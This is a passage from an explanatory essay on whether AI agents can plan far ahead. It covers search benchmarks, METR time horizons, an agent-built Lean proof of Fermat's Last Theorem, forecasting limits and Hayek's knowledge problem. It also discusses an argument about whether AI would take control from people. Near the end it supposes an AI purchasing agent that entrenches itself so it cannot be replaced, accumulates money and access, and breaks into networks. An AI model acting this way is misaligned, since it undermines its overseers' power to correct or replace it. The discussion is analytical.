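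The researchers compared four ways of choosing. A single-step agent took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths but ranked them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulated a short distance along each path before choosing. FLARE, their own method, built a search tree much as AlphaZero does, normally three steps deep. It had a language model score whole simulated paths, used those scores to choose the first step, took that step, and then planned again. The researchers also set traps, first steps that scored well but led away from the answer.

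| Method | Fell into the trap at the first step | Average position of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers on CWQ, the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | Step 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | Step 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | Step 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | Step 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search fell into more traps than the single-step agent, so considering more paths did not help at the first step when the scores were short-sighted. The methods compared all did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced the trap. Better search could also make up for a smaller model. In one of two agent set-ups, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model with FLARE answered 73.9 percent of the CWQ questions correctly, compared with 68.6 percent for the much stronger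 GPT-4o choosing step by step. In the other set-up, the two scored almost the same.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by step-by-step scores can be arbitrarily bad. For any scoring method that prefers action a to action b, one can construct a world in which a leads to a dead end and b leads to an arbitrarily large reward. But this is another worst-case result, and it applies even to an excellent scoring method, because the world is constructed after the scores are fixed. A score trained on long-run results, like the value in AlphaZero's network, can guide an agent well without any search. The paper's own figures support this. On a test with simulated household tasks, FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3 to 77.8 percent, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 percent without building a search tree.

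The paper shows that an agent needs information about later steps when it takes early ones, but not that explicit search is the only way to supply that information. The models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

### How errors add up

An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37 percent, and its chance of completing 500 is 0.7 percent. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 500 steps rises to 61 percent. In the database study, even the best method recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors.

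Independent slips explain only some failures, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, several times on each of a set of tasks. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If independent slips caused all the failures, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. Many of the failures must instead come from things the agent cannot do, which running it again won't fix.

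### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizon, which is different from an agent's planning horizon, is the most widely cited measure of long-task ability. METR pays skilled people to do a task and records how long they take, then has AI agents attempt it. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

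By late 2026 the figure had reached about a working week. METR published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of that length, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

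The trend is better established than the exact figure. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and in January METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its earlier set that take eight hours or longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that a tenfold increase in the time horizon is much easier to achieve from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

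A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent that succeeded at half of 40-hour tasks would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

Results from real workplaces are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal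 gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, which would put the estimates at roughly nine and six hours.

Those ratios are rough. Naam had to convert scores on a different index into METR's hours, and some of the tasks that employees delegated may have been impossible. But METR expects such a gap. Its standard tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and the agents it tested did worse when tasks were messier. People at work also rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, which neither the agents nor METR's paid testers had.

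The November update added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs good enough, though Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The agents' weak results in MerchantBench's simulated year of e-commerce fit the same pattern.

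### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Yet agents have finished one job that mathematicians expected to take years. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had since been trying to translate it into a form that a computer could check. Human readers can fill in obvious steps, but the proof checker Lean requires every step to be written out. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in 11 days. Anthropic says the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

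The first attempts failed because the agents, after some early progress, lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements showing which depend on which. An agent can use the graph to pick a theorem that needs a proof, and can assume other theorems in the graph while different agents prove them. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse earlier work. The graph serves as a long-range plan and a shared memory, so no agent has to hold the whole proof in its context.

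Lean then prevents errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent proved each of the 29,500 theorems correctly with probability 0.999, with no checking. The chance that every proof was right would be about one in 6.6 trillion. Now suppose that each attempt succeeds only half the time, but a checker rejects every faulty proof and the agent tries again. If the attempts are independent, the agent needs about 59,000 on average to prove all the theorems. The expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the chance of success without a checker shrinks exponentially.

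Written-out proofs, like solutions to problems in NP, are quick to check, but checking doesn't show whether a correct theorem will be useful. The agents proved about 800 theorems that the final proof doesn't use, and they would have wasted far more work if their plan had been wrong. Mathematicians already knew that Wiles's route worked, and the agents followed a simplified version of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same translation, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But AI doesn't always need a known route. Anthropic notes that AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics.

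### When the result takes years

A hospital's buyer can also check its steps by confirming that an order arrived, that the price was right and that the wards have enough saline. But it can't tell from these checks whether a cheap contract made a shortage more likely four years later. A purchasing policy can therefore be bad even if thousands of its orders succeed, unlike the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is correct if every step follows from the ones before.

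Waiting for the result doesn't solve this. A rejected proof uses some computer time and the agent can try again from the same point, but the hospital can't go back to January and choose the other supplier. When a shortage occurs, other buyers' decisions and factory problems will also have contributed to it, so the agent may learn little about its own contract from one outcome.

Slow results also make it hard to learn to estimate long-run value well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, and adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AlphaZero could learn from tens of millions of finished games, but a drug buyer whose decisions take five years to play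 out would see two complete outcomes in a decade, and the market would have changed between them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, agents carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Designers could train the AI buyer on a simulated drug supply that covers five years in seconds. The buyer would learn whatever the simulation rewards, and its estimates would be reliable only if the simulated suppliers failed about as often as real ones and for the same reasons.

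## Can more computing power make distant consequences predictable?

A faster computer cannot make up for imprecise measurements. A simulation of a drug supply can cover five years in seconds and still fail to predict the storm that closes a saline factory next September, because January's measurements of the ocean and air are not precise enough.

Even in a very simple system, more computing power cannot make up for missing information about the starting state. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.2, the ninth result is 0.4. Starting from 0.201, it is 0.912. A pocket calculator can do the arithmetic, but a measurement to two decimal places cannot distinguish the two starting numbers, so no computer can predict the ninth result from it. In systems like this, which mathematicians call chaotic, small differences at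 the start grow until they are as large as the system's full range of variation.

### What a better measurement buys

While the error in a forecast of a chaotic system is small, it grows by a roughly constant factor in each period. If the initial error is e₀ and it doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/T)

If a forecast's error starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, after T · log₂(E/e₀) days. Suppose T is two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days. A thousandfold improvement is about ten halvings and adds about twenty days, and a millionfold improvement adds about forty. To see a year further ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

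Forecasting further ahead requires exponentially more precise measurements, just as planning further ahead with a simulator requires exponentially more computation. More computation can help a forecaster indirectly, by improving the model so that it adds less error to the forecast and by extracting more information from existing measurements.

Averages can be predicted further ahead than particular events. A forecaster who cannot say whether a storm will hit the factory on September 20 may still know how often storms hit that coast in September. The hospital can use that figure to decide how much saline to keep in reserve, even without knowing when it will need it.

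### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that forecasts of a particular day's weather stop being useful about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous. Errors in the study's early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks. Later studies changed that estimate only modestly. One found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

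Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a day in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and ran the forecast again, gradually extending the period they were trying to match. Over 732 starting times, this cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent every time. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were about the size of ordinary errors in estimating it.

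The researchers used the later weather to find the right starting point, so this was not forecasting. They showed that some starting states allow much longer useful forecasts, but nobody knows how to identify those states in time. Some of the changes also cancelled GraphCast's own errors. When a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, started from the same corrected states, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least a month. If so, the two-week limit is due more to today's measurements and models than to the atmosphere itself. Some limit would remain, since small errors double about once a day even in GraphCast.

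AI has already improved forecasts at shorter range. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's model makes three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares the gain to about a decade of ordinary progress. The model works from data on a 28-kilometer grid, much coarser than traditional models use, so the gain came from better use of existing information rather than from finer measurements.

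A day's extra warning could let the hospital's buyer order saline before a hurricane reaches the factory, but it wouldn't help the buyer choose a supplier in January.

### Forecasting politics and the economy

There are no known equations that a computer could use to simulate political and economic events, so the evidence about their predictability comes mostly from forecasting contests. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, uses questions about economic and other data series and about events drawn from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, which often concern one-off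 events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

AI forecasters have also improved in other contests. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which covers a wide variety of events, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also pits a team of the ten best AI forecasters against ten human professionals. The AI team's score relative to the professionals was −20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero would be a tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four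 of the professionals still beat every individual AI.

Most contest questions are about whether something will happen. A planner has the harder task of knowing what will happen if it takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

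Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose hospitals tend to switch suppliers when they hear rumors of trouble in the market. Shortages will then be more common after a switch even if switching doesn't cause them. To separate cause from coincidence, the institute is testing AI systems on the strategy game Freeciv. In the game, unlike in the real drug supply, researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

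### How accuracy falls with distance

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared forecasts from language models and prediction markets at different times before an event. Both generally became more accurate as the event approached. Shortly before the event, the markets overtook the models because they incorporated breaking news faster. Longer reasoning over older news could not have made up for the information the models lacked.

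There is much less evidence about forecasts that look years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and considered it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead. They acknowledge that their samples were small and their forecasters rushed.

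A long-range forecast can be useful without giving a date. If a factory has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it closes within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Tetlock and colleagues note that people often get such calculations wrong, usually by underestimating how fast risk accumulates. An AI buyer would do the arithmetic correctly but would still need a good estimate of the annual chance of closure.

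Nobody knows how well current AI systems forecast five or ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. ForecastBench can rank a new system 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the first rankings can reflect only questions that resolved within weeks. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

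### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

If foresight runs out at some distance, extra intelligence should be worth less beyond it. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* to question whether AI systems would take control from people. They accept, for the sake of argument, that powerful AI systems with long-term goals will exist, but they doubt that in several key fields only such systems will be powerful. If they are right to doubt this, people can defend themselves with AI systems that have only short-term goals.

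Here, a short-term goal means producing something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman's main claim is that the returns to intelligence diminish at long horizons. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead, but further out its error grows until it does no better than a forecast of average weather for the season. They expect the same pattern wherever many unpredictable agents interact over a long time. AI would therefore have a large advantage over human engineers but little or none over human chief executives.

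They also doubt that a company would want an AI chief executive. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can explain. A board of directors that accepted a business strategy like that would have to follow it blindly for years. An AI adviser could instead explain how each decision would improve something the board can measure, such as market share, and leave the choice to people.

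Training is also difficult when an agent gets a reward only at the end. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Barak and Edelman also think people may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, and that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker.

The evidence about people comes from Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. The table gives average cognitive scores in standard deviations above the mean.

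| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |

The heads of large companies earn about three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

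One recommendation is that researchers put more effort into AI systems that are restricted to short horizons but just as powerful as long-horizon systems. Such systems could do most of the useful work, and people could also use them to monitor other AI systems and defend computers against hacking.

### Replies to the essay

The essay also appeared on an internet forum, where one objection was that the argument from chaos applies to systems whose states stay within fixed bounds, while technology and wealth can keep accumulating for a very long time. A company can follow a long-term strategy of reinvesting its profits without predicting any particular storm. Barak answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and that a relatively simple baseline captures them best.

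Another commenter agreed that extra intelligence brings the most benefit at middle distances but denied that the skill required also peaks there, because finding a good heuristic is itself a skill that improves with intelligence. The hardness results for simple policies support this objection, since even a rule that is trivial to follow can be intractable to find.

The Swedish scores also drew criticism. If companies choose leaders for several qualities at once, the leaders' average on any one quality will look unimpressive. Suppose ten unrelated qualities matter equally and companies pick the top 1 percent on the total. Those chosen will average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies. The scores are therefore consistent with intelligence being one of many qualities that matter in a leader. They aren't evidence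 about an AI far outside the human range, which might make up in one quality for what it lacked in the others.

Commenters also questioned whether long-term systems would need a large advantage to be widely adopted, since competition might lead almost everyone to adopt them even if they were only slightly more useful.

Some of the essay's premises are out of date. It said that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, but the method has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Agents now complete software tasks that take people days. But most of these tasks are still short-term in the essay's sense, because someone can judge the result when the agent stops, so the prediction about AI engineers has held up well. The evidence about chief executives is weaker. Agents did poorly in MerchantBench's simulated year of e-commerce,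 which is consistent with the essay but could also be because the technology is still improving.

Forecasting contests may soon provide a better test of whether intelligence has diminishing returns in prediction. AI forecasters matched professionals in about a year. If greater intelligence adds little beyond the level of the best human forecasters, AI scores should now flatten. If AI forecasters become much more accurate than professionals, especially on questions a year or more away, the claim of diminishing returns will be hard to maintain.

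### Steering without forecasting

Even if Barak and Edelman are right that no AI will foresee distant events much better than people do, an AI might still be able to bring distant events about. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but many people can keep one upright on an open hand by watching it and moving when it tips.

The formula for error growth shows why this works. Suppose deviations from a goal double every two days, and once a day an agent brings the deviation back down to a small size ε. The deviation never exceeds about 1.4ε, however long the agent continues. If the agent corrects only every 30 days, the deviation grows to about 33,000ε between corrections. Frequent correction can therefore replace foresight if the agent can observe the deviation and has enough power to reverse it.

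The hospital's buyer could keep the wards supplied for a decade by checking deliveries every day, holding a reserve and turning to a second supplier when the first falls behind. It could also make its surroundings more predictable, which would leave it less to forecast. For example, a long contract with guaranteed volumes might persuade a manufacturer to keep a production line open.

An agent with a harmful goal could use the same methods. If the buyer were trying to keep control of the hospital's budget, it could respond to each objection as it arose, or persuade the hospital to route so many orders through it that replacing it became impractical. Neither method would require it to predict who might want to replace it in three years. Money and access are useful in almost any future, so an agent can accumulate them without knowing which future it will face. One commenter on the essay argued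 that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would choose plans that relied on its short-term skills, such as breaking into computer networks.

An agent can also cause harm that it never foresaw. For example, a hospital that buys from the lowest bidder may help drive a manufacturer out of the market. In such cases unpredictability makes the agent more dangerous, because its overseers cannot foresee the harm either. Whether an agent should give any weight to effects that nobody can estimate is a separate, moral question.

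Barak and Edelman's argument does give a reason to doubt one kind of threat, an elaborate plan that works only if a long series of events unfolds as predicted. Their proposed defense also applies to an agent that adjusts its actions in response to feedback, since people can use their own fast AI systems to monitor it and respond. But those systems have to detect the problem before the agent has gained too much control to be stopped.

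Even with feedback, an agent can correct only the errors it finds out about. If the nurses know that the cheaper gloves tear but nobody tells the agent buying them, it will keep ordering them no matter how often it checks its deliveries.

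## What does Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge add?

The torn gloves are a small example of the knowledge problem, Friedrich Hayek's thesis that the facts needed for central planning are dispersed among people and never available to one mind. Hayek directed it against proposals to plan whole economies. It applies less directly to an AI agent that buys supplies for one hospital, because that agent takes part in an economy rather than planning it.

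### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not use its resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner then can't tell whether a ton of steel is worth more in a railway or in a hospital. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Lange expected the board to find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up.

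Lange later thought that computers could do the job faster. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But no country has properly tried planning by computer. Victor Glushkov proposed a Soviet planning network in 1962, but the authorities balked at the cost, which was more than a trillion in today's dollars. Chile's socialist government tried a version with telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup ended it. The record of Soviet planning is therefore weak evidence about what a planner with modern computers could achieve.

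### What the price of tin tells a buyer

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants that a planner who had all the facts would face a problem of pure logic, but argues that nobody has them all. His main example is a shortage of tin, which might arise because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for the metal. People who use tin don't need to know which of these happened, only that tin has become more expensive.

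For example, suppose that canners value their xth ton of tin at (100 − x) thousand dollars, that solder makers value their yth ton at (80 − y) thousand dollars, and that mines produce 100 tons. Each group buys until another ton would be worth less than it costs. At a price of $40,000 a ton, canners buy 60 tons and solder makers buy 40, which uses up the supply.

If a mine closes and only 80 tons are left, sellers can raise the price until it reaches 50. Canners then buy 50 tons and solder makers 30. Suppose instead that the mine stays open, but battery makers discover a use for tin and value their zth ton at 70 − z. The price again rises to 50. Battery makers buy 20 tons, canners 50 and solder makers 30. The canners and solder makers respond in the same way to two different events without having to know what happened.

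A planner who knew all these values would choose the same quantities, since moving a ton from one user to another would gain nothing. Hayek adds that even this planner would need something like prices. Nobody could rethink the whole economy after every small change, so the planner would give each resource a number for its importance and adjust quantities by comparing those numbers. AlphaZero's estimate of a chess position is similar, since it condenses many later consequences into one number.

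### What a better computer would change

One reading of Hayek's argument is that an economy involves too much calculation for any planner. Better computers and algorithms help with calculation, and a recent result in linear programming is a good test of how much. A linear program is the problem of finding the quantities that give the highest total value, or the lowest total cost, when every value, cost and limit is proportional to the quantities involved. Many production and purchasing problems take roughly this form. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written algorithm that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time, meaning the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of quantities and limits, however many digits the figures have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two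 big open problems in optimization.

The new algorithm changes little for a central planner. The standard simplex method searches by moving between corners of the set of possible plans, and *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that it rarely needs many moves in practice. Planning with hidden states also remains hard even if linear programs can be solved quickly.

More importantly, somebody has to supply the table of figures that the algorithm uses. Suppose the hospital can buy gloves at 8 cents or 10 cents each. A program that minimizes cost picks the 8-cent gloves. If a quarter of those tear and nurses have to replace them, each usable glove costs 8 ÷ 0.75, or about 10.7 cents. A faster algorithm would still choose the wrong gloves unless someone corrected the table.

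A second reading is that the facts are local and often tacit, meaning that the people who know them can't fully put them into words. Hayek's examples include a half-empty cargo ship, an idle machine, and surplus stock that someone could use when deliveries stop. Statistics leave out such details because they combine things that differ in location or quality. In a note to *Rules and Order* (1973), now part of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) remarks that computers can digest facts but don't help us find them out.

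That is less true now, because cameras, sensors and models that learn from recordings ascertain facts. Cars now drive themselves, as the Cosmos Institute concedes, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. The hospital's agent might detect the torn gloves by noticing that nurses use a third more gloves per patient. It would have more trouble learning that a filling machine at the supplier's plant is about to fail, because the manager who knows this doesn't want to let customers install a sensor.

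On the third reading, some of the facts don't exist until people choose and trade. Perhaps even the manufacturer doesn't know what price would persuade it to reopen a closed saline line until a buyer makes a real offer. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Sony Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want it partly because they could see and try it.

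A computer can't look up a fact that doesn't exist yet, but it might predict one. Morita guessed correctly before anyone had bought a Walkman, but one success doesn't show how often such guesses fail. A market adds a test of many competing guesses, paid for by the people who make them. A planner who imposed one guess on everybody would have no others to compare it with, however good its predictions were.

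### Can AI move control to the center?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local knowledge has been a good reason for local control, and ask what happens when AI can copy that knowledge. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each manager puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Managers put in more effort if they own their ovens, because they can then earn something even if they stop working with headquarters. As long as only the manager has the local knowledge, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager, so the firm does better if managers own them.

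Now suppose that AI puts the knowledge into a database. Headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and can gain by coordinating the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that a manager could get alone. Central ownership is then better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, it is enough for coordination to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent. Central ownership can also be better with a smaller gain, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. With N cafés and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

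λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and the same α, a λ above about 2.5 is enough if headquarters can handle five cafés, and a λ above about 1.24 is enough if it can handle all ten. AI therefore favors the center both by making local knowledge transferable and by raising K. The model only describes what follows if AI can capture a particular piece of knowledge, and doesn't establish that it can.

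There is some evidence that firms were already moving this way before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. By 1991 Walmart was generating each store's orders automatically. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, though technology is only one possible cause.

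Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, replies that AI does not make central planning viable, even inside a firm, without outside markets that supply prices. Walmart relies on such markets, since it buys from competing suppliers and sells to customers who can shop elsewhere. Davidson also distinguishes information, which AI is good at collecting, from knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. He argues that AI has no access to this knowledge because it works in advance and outside the market.

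That is a good objection to a planner that calculates everything from old data, but a weaker one to an AI agent that makes offers and sees which ones suppliers accept, because such an agent takes part in the market and helps produce the missing facts. The two papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, but they expect some decisions to stay local, including those about rare situations with little data, such as many of a hospital's most dangerous shortages.

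By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, considers "AI socialism" only a superficial answer to Hayek, partly because Hayek was concerned with how new information arises. He also argues that a central authority could be terrible even with perfect information. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s to extract its grain, and five million people died in the famine. Acemoglu's greater worry is that AI companies are centralizing information, so preserving decentralization may require regulation. His argument is about safety, so it would still apply if central control turned out to be more efficient.

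### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that groups sharing a limited resource did better with a coordinator, one AI agent that served every user, than with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. One might expect the reverse if local knowledge favors local control. The resources included a computing budget, a queue for adding changes to shared software, and the calendar of a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

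| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | Team with added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams also tended to stall. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents sharing the computing budget, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

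These results count against any simple rule that separate agents do better. They are weaker evidence against Hayek, because every user dealt directly with the coordinator, so it didn't have to gather facts dispersed among other agents. The teams also had no prices, so an agent that used up the computing budget paid nothing for what the others lost and had no summary of how urgently they needed it.

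In the software queue, the team began to outperform the coordinator once the agents knew the release manager's order of priorities and a lead agent cut the least valuable change. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone. This fits Hayek's view that people on the spot also need some measure of how important their needs are compared with everyone else's.

Missing information was not the main problem in the clinic, at least for Opus 5. Paliskara and colleagues looked at urgent patients who missed their deadlines after their details had arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of these cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the agents had often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. The team beat the coordinator after every agent was told to book urgent patients that day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before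 ending the call. This comparison overstates the team's advantage if the same instructions would have helped the coordinator. Still, a few standing rules helped these agents more than a central planner had.

### Rules as a response to ignorance

Hayek came to see rules, like prices, as a way to use knowledge that nobody has in full. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he calls them "a device for coping with our constitutional ignorance". People can't foresee most effects of their actions, so they rely on rules that have worked in many situations, much as a walker carries a pocketknife without knowing what it will be needed for. People who knew everything and agreed on the importance of every aim would not need rules, because they could work out the best act each time.

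On Hayek's account, useful rules survive because the groups that follow them prosper and others copy them. A rule can therefore reflect more experience than any one follower has, even if none of them can explain why it works. People also have to follow it when breaking it looks harmless, because others make plans expecting them to.

Ignorance can even make it easier to agree on rules. In Hayek's example, mothers would never agree on whose desperately ill child a doctor should see first, but before anyone falls ill, they would readily agree that the doctor should visit in whatever regular order saves the most time. A hospital's wards could agree on how to share scarce saline before they know which of them will run short.

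Hayek acknowledges that rules which evolved this way may prevent frequent minor troubles but not rare events that destroy a society. This weakness matters for powerful technology, since groups can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. A rule's survival is also unreliable evidence that the rule is good, because a group can prosper for other reasons while keeping a bad rule.

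### From a central planner to a single agent

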